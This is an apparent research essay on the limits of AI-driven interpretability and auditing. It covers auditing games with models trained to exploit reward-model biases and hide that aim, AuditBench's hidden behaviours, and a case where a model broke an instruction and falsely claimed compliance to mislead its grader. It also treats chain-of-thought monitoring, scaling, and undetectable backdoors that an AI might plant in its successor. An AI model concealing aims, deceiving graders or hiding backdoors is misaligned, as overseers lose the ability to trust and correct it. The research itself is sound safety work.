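The neural network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero plays well even without the search through possible moves that chess programs normally use. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network looks ahead internally on hard puzzles. A probe could predict the player's move after the opponent's reply from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. They also found an attention head that carries information from the square of that later move back to the square of the immediate one. Setting a single number in this head to zero made the right move much less likely in more than a tenth of the puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the finding to the seventh move of a sequence, counting both players'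 moves, although the evidence there is weaker.

The network doesn't always play the move its look-ahead finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) identifies 8,648 puzzles in which the right move was the top choice in an intermediate layer, but the network's final output was a different move. The look-ahead was working normally, but later layers favoured safer play, and most of the right moves involved a sacrifice. When steered away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

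The same network has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97% of the puzzles, it rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move the network chose. An interpreter could therefore find a planner, understand it correctly, and still make a wrong prediction because learned heuristics elsewhere in the network determine what it does. Likewise, a language model might not carry out a plan visible in its activations, and even if a model hadn't behaved badly, some part of it could still be working towards bad behaviour.

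### Auditing games

In games like these, researchers at least know what the developers rewarded. To measure how well anyone can find an unknown objective, researchers need a model that has one and a correct answer to check the findings against.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 blog post by another researcher, describes a way to test interpretability tools. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it classifies pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher receives only the altered network and has to work out the change using the tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Olah hoped that tools which reliably caught planted problems would also catch real ones. The post adds the condition that the AI isn't actively trying to deceive the tools.

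In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues played a version of this game with a variant of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The planted aim was to please reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited the same model, some of its training documents were about an invented University of Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from liking chocolate in recipes to disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal why.

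Marks and colleagues found that the model also acted on biases it had only read about. Learning 47 separate habits wouldn't explain that, so the model seems to have learned something more like a general aim.

Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had the weights and the training data, and they found it. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations designed to draw out odd behaviour. Their success is weaker evidence that researchers can read networks than it might seem. Anthropic notes that interpretability tools helped auditors win this game by leading them back to the training data responsible, which the auditor in Olah's version wouldn't have had.

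### AI auditors in the same game

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can replay the same game with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can measure how often it wins and which tools help it win.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, tested an agent on the auditing game. The agent could talk to the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools, and it won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis and, unlike a person, sometimes lost its place in a long investigation. When another agent pooled the findings from many runs, the win rate rose to 42%.

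If each run independently has a 13% chance of success, at least one of four runs will succeed 43% of the time. Pooling many runs should therefore have done better than 42%, unless the runs tended to fail in the same ways or the agent combining them couldn't always recognise the right answer. Either problem would limit how much a superhuman AI could gain by running more copies of itself.

Four human teams are too few for a precise comparison, but their three wins suggest the agents were still behind. Anthropic had also developed its agents on this game, which may have raised their scores. Both interpretability tools and searches of the training data were important to winning. In this case, a sparse autoencoder helped only if its training text included the documents about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it may have worked as a complicated search engine for those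 documents.

They therefore tried the game without the training data, using natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original game. To win, the auditor had to discover that the model's odd behaviour exploited known biases of reward models. It won 12 to 15% of the time with the autoencoders and less than 3% without them, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to show a quirk, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, then translated activations from the answer and found text about known reward model biases, with some translations naming the Oxford study.

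This is good evidence that internal states can reveal an aim without access to the data that produced it. The autoencoder started as a copy of the audited model, so it too had learned from the documents, but an auditor could make such a copy of any model whose weights it had. The choice of layer is a more serious problem. The activations came from just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had already found a feature for reward model bias. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to use.

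The translations also didn't help the agents find many more quirks. They mainly helped them connect a quirk to its cause.

Surprisingly, agents that could search only the general training text, which contained the Oxford documents, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents limited to the general text searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and translations gave them no further advantage. The agents with all the data spent most of their effort on the later stages of training, because they expected misalignment to come from there. Translations did improve their success rate, but a better auditor might have questioned that expectation and succeeded using the data alone.

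### A wider test of AI auditors

Testing methods on one planted aim can't show which work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or presenting code as a complete solution when it only passes the tests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from conversations demonstrating it. Additional training made all of them less likely to confess.

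The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt and needed only one to be right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time by conversation alone.

The most useful tools gave the agent better ways to draw out the target's behaviour. In the best one, a helper model wrote a large and varied set of prompts, and the target continued them as plain text, without the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. The rate was 53.2% when the helper got the target to write users' messages, and 51.6% when it supplied the first words of the target's answers. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation. The agent often failed to use them well, and it never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

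Tools that read or changed activations helped on only one of the four groups of models. They included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the words the network would predict if it stopped at that layer. The table gives the average effect of adding one of these tools to ordinary conversation.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change in success rate |
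|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples of not confessing | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Examples of not confessing | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Examples of both, with confessing marked as bad | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Examples of both, with confessing marked as bad | −3.8 points |

Extra tools can harm the agent's performance by distracting it. One tool was meant to steer the target towards honesty, but the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

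In other cases, the agent had good evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. With another model, which opposed regulation of AI, features about AI governance led the agent to ask the right questions, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 by conversation alone. But with each of two prompting tools, the agent succeeded 15 times on the same model.

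Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between finding evidence and using it to narrow as agents improve, which is a reason to think a more capable AI would be a better auditor. On this benchmark, though, much of its advantage might come from asking better questions and drawing better conclusions from the answers. A person with the same helper model could do some of that too.

### Whether planted aims are realistic

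A planted aim is probably easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of what a model represents. An aim that developed alongside the model's other abilities might be spread much more widely. In an auditing game, the auditor also knows there is something to find.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) shows that planted aims can be visible in a model's activations. The researchers added three small aims to each of two models, including promoting an invented dessert brand and arguing for the ancient theory that planets move in epicycles. They described each model's activations using features shared by a set of reference models, then looked for new features in what remained. On average, the relevant new features were 5 to 22 times as active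 on answers that showed a planted aim as on ordinary answers. But the researchers already had prompts that brought out each aim. An auditor looking for an unknown aim would first have to find such prompts.

Training a model to have a particular aim can also make it harder to interpret. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined models that other researchers had trained to show particular behaviours. One set had learned to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule, such as one for when to buy a car. The training had damaged their other abilities, and they sometimes gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a method that compares better and worse answers. The logit lens became more useful for recovering the rule in the models whose general abilities improved the most.

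A similar pattern appeared in 19 models from another set. The logit lens revealed planted behaviour more clearly in models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. An interpretability tool that fails on a damaged model might therefore work better on an undamaged one. However, some of the models trained on documents had the opposite defect. Their activations contained obvious traces of the planted behaviour even on unrelated text. Success rates in auditing games could therefore be higher or lower than they would be for aims that arise naturally, depending on how the researchers trained the model.

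Whether a model hides its objective also affects how easily auditors can find it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent examine five models together. The pair correctly identified the three trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so this result applies to models that sabotage openly.

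### Aims that nobody planted

Audits of ordinary models have found real problems. Anthropic's agents found several unusual tendencies in its Claude 4 models by talking to them, including a drift towards spiritual themes that the company calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Researchers also used translated activations to trace Claude Opus 4.6's occasional answers in Russian to faulty training data. Neither problem is an objective in the sense of an outcome the model works towards.

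An example from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview comes closer. During training, the model had instructions not to use macros, which are shortcuts for longer pieces of code, in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. Its written output didn't explain why. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the translated activations described the line as a way to mislead whatever would grade the work. If that's right, the interpreter found an aim that nobody had planted, though perhaps one that lasted only for that task. But translations can be wrong, and the line looks like an attempt to mislead even without them.

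They tested a similar idea on Claude Opus 4.6. Users asked the model for a random odd number, while a separate instruction contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. As with the rhyme about a mouse, the researchers steered the model by editing the translation of one activation, this time replacing the reward with a penalty. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is evidence that its internal representation of the reward affected its choice. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

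None of these audits found an unplanted objective that holds across many tasks. Current models may not have one, or may have only context-dependent habits like those Mini and colleagues found in the maze agent. The auditors may also have missed one. On the hardest group of AuditBench models, they failed to identify the planted behaviour in nearly four out of five attempts.

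## How the work grows with the size and ability of the subject model

Most of the networks researchers have analyzed in detail are small. The maze agent has 3.5 million parameters, and the language model that Goodfire split into pieces has 67 million. A superhuman AI would have to interpret far larger models, possibly including itself, so even a very good interpreter could fall behind if the work grows faster than its abilities.

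A larger model can take more work to interpret because it has more units, because more of those units affect each other, or because it uses concepts that people lack. Doubling the number of neurons doubles the number of labels an interpreter has to write and roughly quadruples the number of pairs that might interact. A concept the interpreter lacks adds to neither count, but it can stop the interpreter completely. Models also become more capable without getting larger when developers improve the architecture or the training data, and in those cases the number of neurons is a poor guide to how much harder interpretation has become.

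### Describing single units in larger models

In the first measurements, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe neurons in subject models of different sizes, and the descriptions scored lower as the subject grew. Atkinson and Feucht write that the scores "plummet". Making the interpreter larger raised the scores only slowly. If both trends had continued, each new generation of interpreters would have described models of its own generation less well than the previous interpreters described theirs.

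Bills and colleagues thought larger models might score lower because later layers are harder to explain. They also found that training the subject model with a different activation function raised the scores, so size wasn't the only factor. They asked for short descriptions throughout, which may suit a small model's neurons better than a large one's.

Newer descriptions work well on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. It has more than 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, though it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. The two teams scored their descriptions differently, so their results can't be compared directly.

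Results from He and colleagues for sparse autoencoder features suggest that a larger subject model can still be harder to interpret. GPT-5's two scores for each model average 44 for Gemma 2 9B and 27 for Gemma 2 27B. Scores for the interpreters trained specially for each model dropped less, from about 51 to 41. But the results cover only two layers in each of two models, and each model had its own autoencoders, so size may not explain the drop.

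In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied how language models of different sizes represent the same features. They tested more than 100 features, such as whether a text is in French, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each feature, they trained probes limited to 256 neurons, then to fewer and fewer, down to one. If a single neuron detects French as well as 256 do, an interpreter can find the feature easily.

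Larger models represented features with fewer neurons on average, but the trend varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew. Parts of speech and compound words hardly changed, and some very simple features, such as those for spaces or capital letters, were most concentrated in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models learn rarer features and also split coarse ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet. Each of these narrower neurons might be easier to describe, but there are more of them.

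Ablating one neuron (setting it to zero) can also reveal less in a larger model. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, ablating one French neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8%. In the largest, which has about 524,000, ablating one neuron raised it by only 0.2%. Two neurons are too few to establish a pattern, but if such small effects are common in larger models, an interpreter will have to ablate neurons in groups to see what they do, and there are far more possible groups than neurons.

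For image models, size seems to make little difference to how easily people can understand individual units. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well crowd workers understood 767 units from nine models. For each unit, a worker saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. When the examples were photographs, workers chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. The largest model had 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, and some models had trained on 400 million images instead of one million, but neither difference made the units easier to understand. Accuracy fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used images with less extreme activations, so the 80% overstates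 how well people understood any of these models.

### Counting the neurons a model needs

The most direct evidence on the number of units comes from inneratom-ai's November 2026 study of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen are dense, meaning every token passes through all the neurons, and six are mixture-of-experts models. In each model, inneratom-ai kept only the strongest activations at each token, set the rest to zero, and looked for the smallest share it could keep without raising the prediction error by more than 2.9%. That limit is the increase Tigges and colleagues had measured in their own test.

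In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed at each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

Suppose the number of needed neurons N grows as a power of the number of parameters P, so that N is proportional to Pᵃ. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, P grows 100-fold and N grows 20.5-fold, which gives

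a = ln 20.5 / ln 100 ≈ 0.66.

At that rate, a model ten times as large needs about 4.5 times as many neurons per token, so an interpreter that could study each neuron separately would have less work per parameter as models grew.

The number of pairs of needed neurons, however, grows faster than the model. N neurons form about N²/2 pairs, so the number of pairs rises 420-fold, from about 98 million to 41 billion, and the exponent doubles to 1.31. Whether interpretation gets easier or harder relative to a model's size therefore depends on whether the interpreter has to read the interactions between neurons.

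The same calculation for the other dense families gives lower exponents:

| Family | Sizes | Growth in parameters | Growth in needed neurons | Exponent for neurons | Growth in pairs | Exponent for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100-fold | 20.5-fold | 0.66 | 420-fold | 1.31 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23-fold | 6.1-fold | 0.57 | 37-fold | 1.15 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7-fold | 2.3-fold | 0.43 | 5.3-fold | 0.86 |
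| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4-fold | 1.4-fold | 0.24 | 2-fold | 0.49 |

In Qwen3, as in Gemma 3, the number of needed neurons grows more slowly than the model, while the number of pairs grows faster. In OLMo and Granite, both grow more slowly than the model.

Four families are too few to establish a law, especially when their exponents differ this much and each exponent comes from only the smallest and largest models in a family. The exponent is lower in families whose smallest model is larger. Growth may slow as models get bigger, or the families may just differ in shape and training. The exponents also depend on how parameters are counted. About 170 million of the smallest Gemma 3 model's 270 million parameters are in its embedding table. Excluding embedding tables, the largest Gemma 3 model is about 250 times the size of the smallest, and the exponents fall to 0.55 for neurons and 1.09 for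 pairs.

The 2.9% limit may also make the growth look larger than it is. Larger models start with smaller errors, so a 2.9% rise allows less additional error in absolute terms. Some of the additional neurons may be needed only to meet this stricter standard.

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that larger models tend to need a smaller fraction of their activations, although size alone doesn't determine the fraction. In Gemma and Llama models, it finds that the effective rank of the activations, roughly the number of independent directions they spread over, falls as models grow. If so, many neurons in a large model vary together, and an interpreter might be able to describe them in groups.

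In mixture-of-experts models, the share of active neurons needed can depend heavily on whether the count includes the one expert used for every token. *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (2026) reports that the larger Qwen3.5 models need less than 2% of the active neurons in the experts chosen for a token, provided that the always-used expert stays intact. Tigges and colleagues kept about 8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but inneratom-ai calculates that, with the always-used expert included, they kept about 18% of all the neurons active at a token. Ranking all of those neurons together reduces the share to 12%.

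Some of the work may also move from the neurons to the router, which chooses the experts. An expert's neurons look very selective, but they receive only the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method and found that the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting, which an interpreter would also have to explain. inneratom-ai has not repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

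### How many interactions matter

Most of the 41 billion pairs in the largest Gemma 3 model may be unimportant. A computer can calculate the strength of every direct connection, so the interpreter only has to study the ones that affect the result. If each needed neuron had ten important inputs whatever the model's size, the number of important connections would grow as fast as the number of neurons, 20.5-fold. If every neuron mattered to every other one, that number would grow 420-fold. If the interpreter had to consider neurons three at a time, because two affect a third only in combination, the number of combinations would grow about 8,600-fold.

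Existing circuits don't show which of these is closest. Arora and colleagues could control verb agreement with about 100 neurons, which suggests a few connections can be enough for a simple task. But Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. In Goodfire's small model, a robust account of one predicted word took 150 pieces.

The residual stream also gets more crowded. It has 640 numbers at each position in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 5,376 in the largest, an 8.4-fold increase, while the number of needed neurons grows 20.5-fold. The number of needed neurons per number in the stream therefore rises from about 22 to about 53. If directions are random and strengths are equal, as in the rough estimate for Qwen3-32B, the accidental effects on a later neuron would grow by a factor of about 1.6 (√(53/22)), and an interpreter would face more connections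 that look meaningful but aren't.

### Olah's curve

Nobody has a way to count the concepts that people lack. The best-known conjecture about when such concepts appear in models is Chris Olah's. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes it as a curve in which interpretability falls, rises and falls again as models become more capable. On this view, very simple models are easy to interpret, since each coefficient in a linear regression has an obvious meaning. Somewhat more capable models are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. With more capacity, their concepts become clearer, until the models reach about human level. Beyond that, the concepts are still crisp but increasingly alien, and so harder for people to understand.

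Olah's main example of interpretability rising as models improve was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. Zimmermann and colleagues tested a range of models, starting with InceptionV1, and found no further rise. The models' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%. People shown photographs as examples understood units in the more accurate models no better, and people shown images generated to activate a unit did worse on those models. Units in the two newest designs were harder to understand than those in InceptionV1.

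Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 is evidence for the rise but not for Olah's explanation of it. Its last layer became readable without any change in the model's size, so a lack of capacity can't have been the main problem there. But his larger versions had more specific neurons than his smaller ones, as Olah would expect. It's not obvious why architectural improvements helped so much in his experiments when Zimmermann and colleagues' crowd workers found newer designs no easier to interpret. Perhaps an experienced researcher who can study a neuron at length recognises more than a crowd worker who sees 18 images.

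The final fall in interpretability matters most for a superhuman interpreter, but there is little evidence on it. Researchers found look-ahead, a familiar idea from human chess, in Leela Chess Zero's network, but they were looking for it. They could easily have missed an unfamiliar idea in the same network. Gurnee and colleagues' probes have a similar limit, because somebody has to label a feature before using a probe to search for it.

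A model can learn strange concepts before it reaches human level. The small transformer that used Fourier transforms to add was far less capable than a person at almost everything. In a milder case, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that fires on passive verbs, on neighbouring words such as prepositions, and on certain past participles. A person can understand that list, but it doesn't match any standard grammatical category. If networks of all sizes have such units, a model's ability may affect how many it has more than whether it has any.

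Another researcher's post about Olah's views suggests that the final drop in interpretability may happen only because the overseer is human. With enough help from AI, interpretability might keep improving or level off. On that view, a superhuman AI's advantage over people would be greatest with the most capable models. However, the AI would still have to learn the models' new concepts, and it might not be able to, even if it were better than people at most things.

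### Reasoning that models don't write down

A more capable model can also do more reasoning between one word and the next. When a model writes out its reasoning, an interpreter can use the text as a partial guide to what happened inside. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, are better at reasoning without writing anything down. Better pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, lowers perplexity. Later training can also make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expects reading the text to become less reliable as models become more intelligent.

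A model's architecture can also add to the work of interpreting it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once. A model that ran all its layers four times would have no more weights than one that ran them once, but it would have four times as many activations at each token and 16 times as many pairs of activations. Its computation would therefore be much harder to trace.

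*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports, more reassuringly, that larger models follow their written steps more closely. The findings are compatible because a model can follow the steps it writes and also manage without them. An interpreter could then rely more on the steps a large model writes, but when the model writes none, the interpreter would have to recover longer chains of reasoning from the activations.

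### When the interpreter improves too

The analysis so far assumes that the interpreter stays the same while the subject model grows. A laboratory would probably use a better interpreter for each new model, but whether that would be enough to keep up with the added work depends on the scaling exponents.

Suppose each generation of models has ten times as many parameters as the last and trains on ten times as much text, which takes about 100 times as much computation. The laboratory always spends the same share of its computation on interpretation, and its interpreter is always as large as the subject. Each judgement the interpreter makes then costs ten times as much as in the previous generation, so the laboratory can afford ten times as many. If the first model took three months to interpret, the Gemma 3 exponents give these times for the next two:

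| What the work grows with | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed neurons | 3 months | 1.4 months | 0.6 months |
| Pairs of needed neurons | 3 months | 6 months | 13 months |

The interpreter gains on its subject with every generation if the exponent is below 1, and falls behind if it is above 1. If a new model arrives every six months, an interpreter that has to read pairs barely finishes the second model in time and needs about a year for the third. With OLMo's exponent, the second model would take only about two months, even if the interpreter had to read pairs. The published figures are therefore consistent with either outcome.

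A smaller interpreter would need less compute for each judgement, and it might still perform well. The small interpreters that He and colleagues trained did better than GPT-5 on most measures. If an interpreter of fixed size were good enough, the laboratory could make 100 times as many judgements in each generation, which would easily cover the 20-fold growth in pairs. But this saving applies mainly to reading. Experiments require running the subject itself, and each run still takes about ten times as much compute as it did on the previous model.

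A superhuman AI could be far better at interpretation than any human researcher and still understand a smaller share of each new model than of the one before. In the scenario with pairs, the AI makes ten times as many judgements with each generation, while a person working without AI makes no more than before. The AI's lead over that person grows tenfold each generation, but the share of the model it can interpret in three months halves.

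These calculations assume that the interpreter understands what it reads. One way to give it the right concepts is to build it from the subject model, as researchers do with natural language autoencoders. Lek and colleagues tested four of these and found that the explanations didn't get worse as the interpreter and subject grew together, though most claims in them were unsupported or contradicted.

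An interpreter built from a successor model might share the aim the researchers want it to find. If they trust only the older model, it has to interpret a system that may have learned concepts it lacks. It could still succeed, because people worked out how the small transformer was adding even though they hadn't expected the method, and recognising an idea is often easier than inventing it. But the older model needs time to learn what is new in its successor. If AI research speeds up enough that the next model arrives before it has finished, the interpreter will fall behind even when the number of neurons is manageable.

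Developers can also influence how fast the work grows. inneratom-ai studied ordinary models, which their developers hadn't trained to be easy to read. Gao's team trains models to have few connections, which directly limits the interactions an interpreter has to follow. An AI that designs its own successor could also choose a more readable design, if that design is capable enough to be worth building. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 makes this choice when it replaces many of its weights with code.

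## What computational complexity says about reading any network

The growth rates for Gemma 3 and OLMo describe particular models. Computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, provides limits that don't depend on which models exist. These limits also apply to a superhuman AI, because it is a program running on a computer. In this theory, a method is efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. If a question about networks has no efficient method, no interpreter can answer it quickly for every large network.

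### A network built from a formula

Take a formula with three variables, each of which is true or false:

(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃).

A network of four neurons can compute this formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The first clause fails only when x₁ and x₂ are 0 and x₃ is 1, and one neuron can detect that case. Two more neurons do the same for the other two clauses, and the fourth produces the output.

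| Neuron | Activation | Equals 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| a | max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂) | the first clause fails |
| b | max(0, x₁ − x₂ − x₃) | the second clause fails |
| c | max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) | the third clause fails |
| Output | max(0, 1 − a − b − c) | no clause fails |

On the input (1, 0, 1), the first three neurons are at 0 and the output is 1. On (1, 1, 1), neuron c is at 1 and the output is 0. The output neuron fires only on inputs that satisfy the formula, so to find out whether it ever fires, an interpreter has to determine whether the formula has a solution, which is the satisfiability problem.

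A formula with three variables has only eight possible inputs, but one with 300 has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Clever methods solve many formulas of that size, but no known method is efficient for all of them. Extra labour helps very little with trying every input, because each added variable doubles the number of inputs. Agent-4's 300,000 copies, at 50 times human speed, would do 15 million times as much work as one copy at human speed, which is enough for only about 24 more variables.

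*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar construction to prove that a basic question about networks is NP-complete, namely whether some input within given limits produces an output within given limits. (The inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, so the proof adds neurons that force each input in a solution close to 0 or 1.) Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, in this case by running the network once. But an efficient method for finding solutions would also lead to efficient methods for thousands of other problems, and nobody has found one for any of them. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though this remains unproved.

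The network in the example is easy to read because every neuron has an exact label and the algorithm is clear. An interpreter could understand a 300-variable version just as well and still not know whether its output neuron ever fires. The question of whether a language model ever writes insecure code has the same form. Someone who knows that "2024" is the trigger can demonstrate it by running the model, but an interpreter that has found no trigger may have no short proof that none exists.

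Beliefs about how hard these problems are can also be wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a conjecture that the time needed to solve such formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. OpenAI has refuted it, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Satisfiability is still NP-complete, but easier than most experts had assumed.

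The limits are stricter for some other designs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Bergsträßer and colleagues that verifying even simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers whose attention heads each copy from a single position. The memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. This rules out an efficient method, and the result doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture. The paper also cites Agarwal's proof that, for architectures able to run any program, no method, however long it runs, can always determine whether a model has a given alignment property. This proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has.

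### Which questions about circuits are hard

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed how computationally hard it is to answer the questions researchers ask when they look for circuits in multilayer perceptrons, which are also a component of transformers. A question can be much harder to answer for every possible input than for a few known ones.

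| Question | Known inputs | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons are active on one set of examples but not on another? | Efficient | Unknown |
| Can some set of at most k neurons reproduce the output by itself? | NP-complete | Probably harder still |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | At least as hard |
| Does the output stay the same whichever k neurons are removed from a chosen group? | As hard as an NP-complete problem | At least as hard |
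| Which neurons can reproduce the output, including at least one that the set can't do without? | Efficient | Unknown |

Finding neurons that respond to a concept is easy, and AI interpreters already match people at this kind of work. The smallest circuit for a behaviour is hard to find. Qwen3-32B has about 3 × 10⁴⁶³ sets of 100 MLP neurons, and an interpreter can't rely on any shortcut to find the smallest set sufficient for the behaviour in every network. The problem is still hard in shallower networks.

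Accepting an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty either. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or get arbitrarily close to the smallest size in return for more computing time. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of method that may occasionally be wrong.

The last row of the table describes a more modest goal that an interpreter can reach. One way to reach it is to switch off neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons still on just before the change are enough to produce the output, but not without the neuron that was switched off next. The set may still contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues think that a popular automated method for finding circuits, which removes components one by one, mostly finds sets like these.

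For many purposes, an interpreter may not need the smallest possible group of neurons. Arora and colleagues controlled verb agreement with about 100 neurons, and their result is useful even if 90 would have been enough. The effect of removing neurons from a group matters more, because one part of a network can compensate for the loss of another. An interpreter can try all of the roughly one million combinations in a group of 20 neurons, but a group of 100 has about 10³⁰, which is too many to try.

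The difference between the two columns may also explain why some circuits look right in tests but fail elsewhere. Researchers can translate the NP-complete questions about known inputs into formulas for existing satisfiability solvers, which often work well. There is probably no efficient translation of this kind for the question of whether a small circuit matches the network on every possible input.

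### Behaviour that someone has hidden

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some kinds of model can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient test reveals, even to someone who has all the weights and training data.

One of those assumptions is that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. In November 2026, Anthropic published a faster quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the algorithm exploits the algebraic structure of a special family of lattices. The assumption behind the hidden behaviour concerns general lattices, which lack that structure. Anthropic found no better attack on general lattices, and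 the Cryptography Incident Review Group considers Anthropic's other results meaningful evidence that systems built on them are secure. The assumption is therefore intact. Goldwasser and colleagues also have a result for small ReLU networks that relies on a different problem, so progress on lattices wouldn't remove the limit entirely.

This result shows what a deliberate adversary could do, not that ordinary training hides anything in this way. But the adversary could be an AI that designs its successor, as Agent-4 does. A superhuman interpreter given only the finished weights might then be unable to find what Agent-4 had hidden.

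Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble any program, including a neural network, so that an efficient observer learns nothing from the code beyond what the program does. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Hilton works, acknowledges that analysing weights scrambled this way would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each new structure as it forms. An interpreter with that record would have information that the finished weights may not reveal.

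### Whether trained networks are easier

All these theorems allow for easy cases. A problem can be NP-complete because of its hardest instances, even if most of the ones people meet are manageable. Training adjusts a network to predict text or classify images, and there is no obvious reason why this should make the network as hard to analyze as the hardest formulas.

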